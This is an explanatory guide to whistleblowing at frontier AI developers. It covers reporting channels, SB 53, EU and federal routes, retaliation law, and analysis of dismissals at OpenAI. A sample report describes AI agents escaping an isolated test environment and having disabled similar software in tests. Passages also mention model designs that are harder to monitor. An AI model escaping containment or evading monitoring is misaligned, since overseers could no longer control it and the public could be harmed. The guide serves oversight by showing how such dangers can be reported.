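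Senior managers can be easy to reach and still change nothing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes messaging Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, about Google's role in supplying the Department of Homeland Security. Dean suggested emailing three other leaders. The employee sent them a detailed account of alleged abuses in immigration enforcement, and eventually left. The dispute was about a customer, and executives may treat such disputes as business decisions even when they listen politely.

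An anonymous line does little to conceal who reported a test result if only three people saw it. The employee could leave out details that point to them, but an investigator may then have nothing to check. OpenAI warns its staff that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. A line that allows two-way communication eases this problem, since the investigator can ask follow-up questions.

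A board can overrule the chief executive, which no manager can do, but it is hard to get a report to the directors and to get them to check it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a memo and screenshots but acted before interviewing several of the people involved. An employee can make a report to the board easier to check by separating what they saw from what they heard, and by naming the people and records that could confirm each point.

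### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public document on raising concerns from the three leading American developers. Anthropic lists its channels on a web page last updated in July 2026. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies. It described those internal policies for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey that prints companies' own answers.

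| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives safety reports | Managers, the Compliance team, or an anonymous Integrity Line that Compliance runs | An emergency response system, a general forum for concerns, or an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Managers, compliance staff or an anonymous hotline |
| When directors see them | When Compliance, with expert advice, decides to take a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee | Its October 2024 policy promised a route to directors for reports about the executive in charge of that policy | Some Alphabet directors sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, but that is a governance forum, not a reporting channel |
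| Promise against retaliation | Protects people who report, help a colleague, join an investigation or refuse to take part in misconduct | Penalties for people who retaliate, and a set procedure for investigating claims | The same two promises as Anthropic |
| Reports to regulators | Allowed without telling the company | Protected, by the company's own account | Protected, by the company's own account |

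At a minimum, SB 53 requires that covered employees' anonymous reports reach directors every quarter. Federal law also requires a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting. This requirement now applies to Anthropic as well as Google's parent, Alphabet, but it does not extend to complaints about dangerous models.

At OpenAI, how an employee labels a report affects how the company handles it. The company treats a breach of law or policy as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it assigns an investigator with no conflict of interest. A worry that a model could harm people is an "AI Safety Concern". Compliance handles these concerns by checking whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this check, which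 it says is not a formal investigation.

Some facts can be reported as both misconduct and a safety concern. For example, if managers deliberately skipped a test that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, they also intentionally breached policy. The employee should report it as both, because a misconduct report leads to an investigation.

OpenAI's policy on outside reports goes further than the law. Staff may take concerns to Congress or to any agency authorised to receive them, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. As worded, the promise would cover an engineer outside the safety team who warned a senator about a danger that broke no law, whereas SB 53 would not. But OpenAI can revise the policy, and an engineer fired anyway might have to persuade a court that the promise was part of their employment contract. Outside the EU, the policy's definition of personnel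 also leaves out former employees.

An Anthropic employee who learns of a skipped test should check whether the company's Responsible Scaling Policy or its Frontier Compliance Framework required it, and cite the framework if it applies. Anthropic calls the scaling policy voluntary, so skipping a test that only this policy requires may be legal. The company published the framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Skipping a test that the framework requires breaches state law, and any employee can report it to the attorney general.

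Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel has a narrow scope. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that the company's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time.

Google DeepMind said in its survey response that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the whistleblower may go to regulators. xAI said its policy was private, covered only violations of law and set no deadlines.

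These survey answers are not a safe basis for deciding to go to a newspaper. One question was whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders, including accredited journalists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most generous answer. But OpenAI's note beneath its answer mentions only government agencies, and its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Google DeepMind's contracts at the time included a lifetime ban on public criticism.

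### How willing AI workers are to speak

In October 2026, the press article *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety concern in an internal meeting. The figure comes from a survey by the company Movchan Agency.

The headline overstates the finding. Mousicos says the question asked about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern that people had kept to themselves because raising it felt professionally risky. Someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count towards the 82 percent, even if they told their manager privately an hour later. Most "AI workers" are also not employed by a frontier developer. Without the number of respondents, the agency's recruitment method and the exact wording of the question, the figure cannot serve as an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

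The most common reason people gave was fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42 percent), followed by fear of losing equity (40 percent). Laws against retaliation can help protect equity, but they do much less to prevent blacklisting, because an applicant who never gets an interview can rarely find out why.

Interviews give more direct evidence about frontier developers, but they cover far fewer people and come from campaigners. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One insider said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

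That discomfort is a good argument for publishing the policies, because an employee can then read them without anyone noticing. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

The survey that Ganz and Koch cite suggests that staff have no more faith in officials. Better numbers may come from a questionnaire that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of six frontier developers. It covers barriers to speaking up and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Participation is voluntary, so employees with a grievance may still be overrepresented.

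### State attorneys general and New York's appeal

For a covered employee who reports a danger outside the company, California's attorney general is the safest choice, but the office may be able to do little except warn other officials if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to report it through her office's secure portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She did not name a company or an investigation in the appeal.

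James's office can already enforce New York's data-security law, the SHIELD Act, and bring civil cases over fraud, hacking and breaches of privacy. From January 1, 2027, it can also sue companies that violate the RAISE Act. These powers give the office grounds to pursue a developer whose agents broke into someone else's computers. It is less clear that the office can act on a practice that is merely "unsafe", even though the appeal asks for such reports.

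The invitation does not change who is protected. A New York employee who goes straight to the portal could still lose the protection of section 740. SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher in San Francisco who warns another state's attorney general. California's section 1102.5 may cover the researcher's report of lawbreaking, but if a danger breaks no law, the researcher should report it to California first.

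Anonymity can make up for some of this, since a company cannot easily punish someone it has not identified. That protection fails if the state's first letter to the company quotes a document that only two people had seen.

### Federal agencies and Congress

The best federal agency to tell depends on the kind of danger. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and employs people who could understand an alarming result, but it cannot order a company to stop. The FBI can investigate a break-in. The SEC can act if a company misled investors. It set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Anyone who might need Dodd-Frank's protection should write to the SEC before the company has a chance to retaliate.

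Members of Congress can publicise a problem, question executives and demand records, as Casar and Blumenthal tried to do after the OpenAI incidents. They are a poor choice for reporting a danger that must be stopped within days. SB 53 may not protect an employee in California who reports only to Congress, so it is safer to tell a federal agency too.

### The European route

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is open to people with a professional connection to a model's provider. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the matter falls under its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional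 cases.

For its first months, the tool offered only confidentiality. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to ban retaliation, has automatically covered reports about the AI Act only since August 2, 2026.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the same day. It can demand documents, test a model, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a whistleblower should expect it to start by talking to the company. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". These discussions could resolve a misunderstanding about documentation, but they would also give a dishonest company time to prepare.

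Suppose an employee in Dublin learns that an American developer has hidden a serious incident from the AI Office. The employee can report this directly to the AI Office, and Irish law should protect them. A colleague in San Francisco could report it the same way but would probably have no European protection because, according to AIWI, the Directive's safeguards depend on a contract governed by EU law. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of protected reports either, so the colleague would do better to tell California's attorney general as well.

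The European Commission also runs a similarly named *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Unlike the whistleblower tool, it requires people to give their identity and contact details, so an employee who used it by mistake would lose their anonymity.

European law protects some people who go public. OpenAI's policy summarises the conditions for its EU staff, who are protected if they reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if they reasonably fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. No American law gives employees of private AI companies a comparable right.

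### Outside evaluators

An evaluator who already tests a company's models will understand a report faster than almost any official, and staff may find the evaluator easier to talk to. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves if they expect managers to learn what they said.

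Employees have good reason to be cautious about reporting to evaluators, because SB 53 does not protect such reports and OpenAI dismissed an evaluator's contact in autumn 2026.

A company that wants honest reviews can fix most of this by stating in writing that staff may answer an evaluator's questions fully, that managers will not see who said what, and that the evaluator may report a serious danger to a named government office. Until a company does so, an employee should answer an evaluator truthfully when authorised, but take an urgent warning to a recipient that the law recognises.

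### What Jacob Coxon's warning achieved

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

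Several current Anthropic employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, called him "correct", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The same Reuters report found that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, with responses from lawmakers who seldom get involved in the subject.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists ideas including a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee on AI and a ban on superintelligence. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on October 5 with representatives of the companies. Three of the companies agreed to attend after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher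 Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Few officials who received a confidential report could have drawn so much attention to the problem in a month. But some of the proposals were not new. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said in July that he had been working on AI legislation for "quite a while". House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them.

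Coxon's post was not a protected disclosure, because SB 53 does not cover former employees or statements to the public. He also had less need of protection than most whistleblowers. He had already left, had no vested equity to lose and was not revealing a secret, since Anthropic has itself warned investors about existential risks from AI.

The post became famous for its claims about what developers believe and how fast they are moving, which a regulator cannot check by asking for a file. If an employee instead told the attorney general that Anthropic had released a particular model on a particular date without a test that its compliance framework requires, hardly anyone would hear of it, but an investigator could ask for the test records and find out within days whether the employee was right. If so, the state could sue.

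Public warnings work better than specific reports for changing the law or public opinion, but a specific report is better for stopping a particular practice at one company. A person can do both, as long as they keep the confidential facts out of the public statement.

Many insiders speak to journalists anonymously. AIWI counted sixteen such cases about AI safety in the twelve months to February 2026. A good reporter can protect a source, check the story with other people and publish what an official has ignored. But the employee is relying on the reporter's care rather than any statute, and in the United States has almost no legal protection if the company works out who talked.

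### How much to reveal

A report needs only enough detail for the recipient to check it and act, which is usually much less than the employee knows. It is often safer to describe where the evidence is than to copy it, and copying carries its own legal risks. OpenAI, for instance, treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects the removal.

| Subject | What a first report needs | What to leave out |
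|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Who could reach them without permission, and through which system | The weights, passwords and access keys |
| Security flaws | The system affected, the possible harm, and who decided not to fix it | Working instructions for an attack, unless the person who must fix it asks for them through a secure channel |
| Dangerous biology | The name of the test, the result, the company's own limit and who saw the result | The model's answers and the prompts that produced them |
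| Classified work | Nothing outside channels approved for classified material | Even a general description, until a lawyer or inspector general has advised |

Take the engineer who finds that AI agents can escape from a test environment. A first message to the attorney general could read:

> On December 3, I found that AI agents could reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be isolated. The logs record their attempts. I told my manager that afternoon. The tests are still running, although the company's published safety framework requires a pause. I believe escaped agents could disable hospital systems, because in tests last month they disabled similar software. I can identify the logs and explain the flaw to someone who can keep the details secure.

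The message gives a date, a decision, a rule and a likely harm, all of which an investigator can check. It would not help anyone attack the company.

Revealing classified information without authority can be a crime, whatever the motive, so a state hotline or an ordinary company line is not suited to concerns about classified work. An employee can usually report the concern to the inspector general of the agency that commissioned the work. Federal law (41 U.S.C. 4712, with a parallel statute for defence contractors) also protects many contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger. That protection does not authorise anyone to reveal classified material to a person who is not cleared to receive it, and separate rules apply to work for the intelligence agencies.

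Joshua Achiam objected to the "right to warn" letter on the grounds that releasing a company's secrets can itself be dangerous. His objection applies to some extent to confidential reports too, because officials and evaluators can be careless and hackers can break into their systems. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The Information reports that AI companies have also lobbied against whistleblower laws, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets.

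A confidential report seldom needs to contain the most dangerous material. If the recipient needs to see it, a company can show the files in a secure room, record who opens them and limit each reviewer to part of the evidence, as Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews.

Silence also creates security risks. If a company has left its model weights poorly protected, a thief can find them without a whistleblower's report. Employees who have no official they can safely tell may go to a journalist, who is less likely than a regulator to have a secure room.

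## Proving retaliation and repairing the loss

An employee can report the right facts to the right official and still lose a retaliation case. Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for a report. They cite missed deadlines, rudeness or a leak, and sometimes those are the real reasons.

### What each side has to prove

In California, an employee who claims retaliation has to show that four things are more likely than not:

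- they made a report that the law protects;
- the employer knew about the report or suspected it;
- the employer then harmed them, for example by dismissing them;
- the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision.

If the employee succeeds, the employer can still win by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway, for legitimate reasons independent of the report. To meet this standard, it must convince a jury that its version is highly probable.

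Suppose an engineer in San Francisco emails a manager on March 2 to report that the company skipped a safety test its published framework requires. On March 20 the company dismisses the engineer, citing missed deadlines. The email and the manager's reply prove that the engineer made the report and that the company knew about it. If a vice-president who never saw the email made the decision, the engineer could try to show that the manager had pushed for the dismissal.

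The engineer can connect the report to the dismissal by pointing to the 18 days between them and to a good performance review in February. California also presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report of lawbreaking, although the employer can rebut this. The presumption does not seem to cover the warnings of danger that SB 53 protects, because they come under a different chapter of the Labor Code.

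The company's best defence would be older records, such as a written warning in January about missed deadlines, or proof that it had dismissed two colleagues for the same failing. A complaint that the manager wrote on March 19 would be much less convincing.

The engineer could win even if the missed deadlines were real. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said he had reported a supervisor's order to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG said it had fired him for poor sales. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this reason false, because his report could also have contributed to the decision.

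The employee does not have to prove that the employer acted out of ill will, at least under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses a similar test. The US Supreme Court held this in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). A manager who likes a whistleblower but fires them because the report upset a client has still retaliated.

### OpenAI's reasons for the October dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The same day, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depends on, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

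The researchers published a reply on October 8. OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

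*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to contacts with METR, the evaluator that investigated it. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that the evaluator work was at least part of the complaint.

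OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled or who received it. A possible answer appeared in press reports later in October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had taken part in the METR investigation.

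*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. An incident like that could make any company stricter about secrets, which would be a reason for the dismissals other than retaliation. It could also explain why OpenAI fired people in October for conduct that managers had tolerated in August.

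### The researchers' reply

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and answered the allegations they had heard:

- **A leak to the press.** The Information had published an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. The three said they were not its source and did not know who was. They added that the article had damaged their own work on getting companies to limit such designs.
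- **Contacts with METR.** Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The three wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
- **Contacts with other companies.** Balesni was working on a joint commitment by AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. The letter states that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
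- **An executive's email.** OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **A memo at board level.** The three had heard rumours that they had shared one. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

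They also denied telling the media about their dismissals.

Each posted an account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any and called the dismissals "pretextual", NPR reported. Wang said the stated reason was the executive's email.

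The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

Koch and two co-authors thought the dismissals contradicted OpenAI's public commitments. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch argued that OpenAI had therefore promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The criticism is fair if the dismissed employees shared only what the investigation needed, but a company's promise to work with evaluators does not allow every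 employee to decide what evaluators see.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. As of early December, no lawsuit by the researchers and no settlement had become public.

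The lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### Does California protect a conversation with an evaluator?

A report to METR would probably not be protected by itself. METR is a private non-profit, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers reports to it. The three people who wrote the letter could lose under both laws even if a jury believed everything in it.

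"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. That would be a strong answer to a charge that he had spoken without authorisation, but it does not make METR a legally recognised recipient of whistleblower disclosures.

The researchers have better arguments if they also told other people the same things. Balesni says he dealt with his managers, executives and board members. Korbak studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. If either told a manager that the company was breaking its safety framework, section 1102.5 would protect that report, whatever they later told METR. SB 53 could also protect a warning to a manager about a catastrophic danger, because their jobs probably made them covered employees.

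An employee's report to a manager would still count as a disclosure if the manager already knew the information. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a bartender's complaint about unpaid wages was a disclosure even though the nightclub owner who fired the bartender already knew about them. The three researchers' letter describes open disagreement inside OpenAI but doesn't identify a particular report of this kind, so a lawyer would have to look for one in their emails.

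Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes may go to a government agency. If an OpenAI executive had written that Korbak's information might reach a regulator through METR, that message could support a claim, but nobody has produced such a message.

OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* not to retaliate against people who take part in an investigation. Korbak could argue that this promise covers an investigation OpenAI commissioned. The company could reply that the policy refers to its internal investigations into misconduct and does not excuse careless handling of secrets.

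Legislators could settle the question by adding one more recipient to SB 53: "any person whom the developer has engaged to evaluate its models or investigate an incident". The amendment could still let companies discipline staff who give an evaluator secrets unrelated to the evaluation.

### How a claim might go

The table sets the public evidence against what a California court would need.

| Question | What helps the researchers | What helps OpenAI |
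|---|---|---|
| Did they make a protected report? | They worked on risks that SB 53 covers and dealt with managers and directors | Nobody has publicly identified a report to a recipient the law recognises |
| Did OpenAI know? | Balesni says that senior people knew of his work | The people who decided may not have known of a particular report |
| Did OpenAI harm them? | It dismissed them | Not in dispute |
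| Did the report contribute? | The dismissals came about a month after METR published its findings, and two of the three say managers cited contacts with outsiders | Those contacts may not count as protected reports |
| Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway? | OpenAI has given no public details, and says it agrees with their recommendations | It says it found repeated violations after an investigation |

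A court would judge each person separately, so one could win while the others lost. Wang's case looks quite different from Korbak's because the reason she was given concerns an inbox, not METR. She had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularised it. OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who signed, so support for the petition is unlikely to explain her dismissal by itself, though a more prominent role in it might.

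The public evidence does not show why OpenAI dismissed any of them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the three had pushed to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders examine them, which is a possible motive for retaliation. But people who regularly talk to outsiders about unreleased models also have more chances than most to break a confidentiality rule.

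### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable future AI. In April 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that they could not establish what the two had leaked.

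In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with members of the board. He said the human resources department then gave him a warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

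If a witness or a document confirmed that last conversation, OpenAI would struggle to prove it would have fired Aschenbrenner anyway. But he would first have had to show that he made a protected report. In 2024, poor security around a model usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 probably did not cover his memo. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit the memo much better because it has a clause on security vulnerabilities.

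In the other case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, after she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO.

Opposing a lawful product is not a protected disclosure, so she would have to show that she had reported a breach of law or a danger that a statute covers. If she could, the case would depend on the discrimination finding. An investigator would want to know who had complained, whether the complaint came before or after her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers after similar findings.

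| Dismissal | OpenAI's reason | The employee's answer | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Leaking information | The document was safe to share, and the security memo decided the matter | The document he shared, and notes of the dismissal meeting |
| Safety executive, January 2026 | Sex discrimination against a colleague | The allegation is false | The original complaint, its date and the treatment of similar cases |
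| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information | They followed the rules as they then stood, and an IT failure explains the inbox | The rules in force, any approvals and the investigation's file |

OpenAI's reason in the executive's case has nothing to do with safety reports, so it can defeat a claim if it is true and serious enough. In the other two cases, OpenAI objected to how people had shared information. Even though that information concerned safety, sharing it could be an independent and lawful ground for dismissal, but only if the law did not protect it.

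### What outsiders cannot see

Employers often have mixed motives. A manager may sincerely believe that a researcher mishandled secrets and also be glad to lose a persistent critic. The contributing-factor test works reasonably well in such cases because the employee does not have to prove that the report was the main reason for the employer's action. But the test only helps someone who made a protected report.

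Both sides also hold evidence that the public has not seen. OpenAI has the investigation file, and the researchers know what they wrote. The company may have good reasons for saying little, such as the privacy of other employees or the risk of a lawsuit, so its silence is only weak evidence that it has no supporting evidence. If a contract sends a dispute to private arbitration, the evidence may never become public.

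Disappearing messages can protect a source or a sensitive investigation from hackers, and many careful people use them. But once a message is gone, neither OpenAI nor the researcher can use it to show whether there was a leak. An employee who expects a dispute is safer turning the setting off, because deleting relevant messages at that point can damage their case.

California Labor Code 980 generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but it allows them to request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Not enough is public to tell whether OpenAI's reported check of personal phones met that condition.

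OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing them. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule about what an evaluator may see during an emergency. Dated copies of the policies would show which rule applied to each message.

Unclear rules alone would not make the dismissals illegal, because an at-will employer may fire someone for breaking a rule that nobody had explained properly. The confusion still matters as evidence, since a jury may doubt that a company would have fired a valued researcher over a rule it had not finished writing.

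Anyone asked to judge such a case, whether a director, a regulator or a congressional investigator, should ask for:

- the date on which the investigation began, and what prompted it;
- the policies in force when the employee shared each item, with any approval from a manager;
- what the company did to other people who broke the same rule;
- messages between the people who made the decision.

An investigation that began the day after an employee criticised an executive would look suspicious, but one that began with a security alert weeks before anyone raised a concern would support the company's defence.

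Employees can preserve some evidence themselves. California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so someone in Korbak's position should not secretly tape the meeting. They can write down what each person said as soon as the meeting ends, and email the company to ask for its reasons in writing.

### A worked example of compensation

Suppose a company unlawfully fires an engineer who earns $360,000 a year, or $30,000 a month. The engineer also has $1.44 million in unvested shares, which would have vested over the next 48 months at $30,000 a month. These figures are invented.

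The engineer finds no work for nine months, then takes a job at a non-profit that pays $20,000 a month and gives no shares. A court rules for the engineer 24 months after the dismissal. Leaving aside interest, tax and changes in the share price, the losses by that date are:

- $270,000 in salary from nine months without work;
- $150,000 from fifteen months of earning $10,000 less;
- $720,000 in shares that would have vested by then.

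That comes to $1.14 million. Another $720,000 in shares would have vested over the following two years, so an engineer who never returns could lose $1.86 million, even if their salary recovers immediately.

Back pay replaces the earnings lost between the dismissal and the judgment, minus what the engineer earned elsewhere. The amount depends heavily on whether the court counts unvested shares. The table assumes that an engineer who gets the job back also regains the old share grant and stays until the remaining shares vest.

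| What the court orders | Cash | Shares still to vest | Total | Compared with a loss of $1.86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay, salary only | $420,000 | None | $420,000 | $1.44 million short |
| Back pay, including shares | $1.14 million | None | $1.14 million | $720,000 short |
| Double back pay, salary only | $840,000 | None | $840,000 | $1.02 million short |
| Back pay, salary only, and reinstatement | $420,000 | $720,000 | $1.14 million | $720,000 short |
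| Double back pay, salary only, and reinstatement | $840,000 | $720,000 | $1.56 million | $300,000 short |
| Double back pay, including shares, and reinstatement | $2.28 million | $720,000 | $3 million | $1.14 million over |

Double back pay that covers only salary restores less than ordinary back pay that includes the shares. California's whistleblower laws, unlike Dodd-Frank and the federal bill, do not double back pay. A California court can compensate for distress and, in some claims, award punitive damages, but those amounts are much harder to predict than salary.

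The award also depends on which day's share price the court uses. If the price doubled between the dismissal and the judgment, the $720,000 in shares that should already have vested would be worth $1.44 million. A court that used the price on the day of the dismissal would leave the engineer $720,000 worse off.

A company can also reduce the award if it discovers after the dismissal that the employee had committed misconduct. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, the employer learned during the lawsuit that the employee had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court held that she could still sue. But if the employer proved it would have fired her for the copying, it would usually owe back pay only up to the date it found out, and would not have to reinstate her. If the same rule applied to the engineer and the company discovered copied files after six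 months, back pay including shares would fall from $1.14 million to $360,000.

### Delay, legal costs, visas and future jobs

A retaliation case that goes to appeal is likely to take more than two years. UBS fired Trevor Murray in 2012, after he told a supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2022. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2024, but in February 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a flaw in the jury instructions, leaving him without a final judgment 13 years after he was fired.

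California courts can temporarily block a whistleblower's dismissal. Such an order is worth more to the whistleblower than a large award years later, because it preserves their salary, their shares and often their right to stay in the country. A judge may hesitate to grant it if the company plausibly accuses the whistleblower of leaking secrets, because the order would restore their access to those secrets.

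In California, employees generally have one year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner and three years to sue under section 1102.5. Filing a complaint is free, but an investigation can be slow.

An employee who wins in court can usually make the company pay reasonable legal fees, but one who loses or settles may have to cover their own. If the company in the example offers $600,000 after six months and the engineer's lawyer takes 40 percent of any settlement, the engineer would keep $360,000, less than a third of the $1.14 million loss. With a 40 percent chance of winning the full amount at trial, refusing the offer would be worth an average of $456,000 before legal fees, but the engineer would wait another 18 months and probably get nothing. Many people would settle. The company might then ask for confidentiality, and the public would never learn whether the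 complaint was sound.

The nine months without work may be impossible for engineers on a work visa. Holders of an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. If they have left, the company may have to sponsor a new visa before they can return to work, even if a court orders reinstatement. Back pay also does not compensate for a partner's lost career or a child's change of school.

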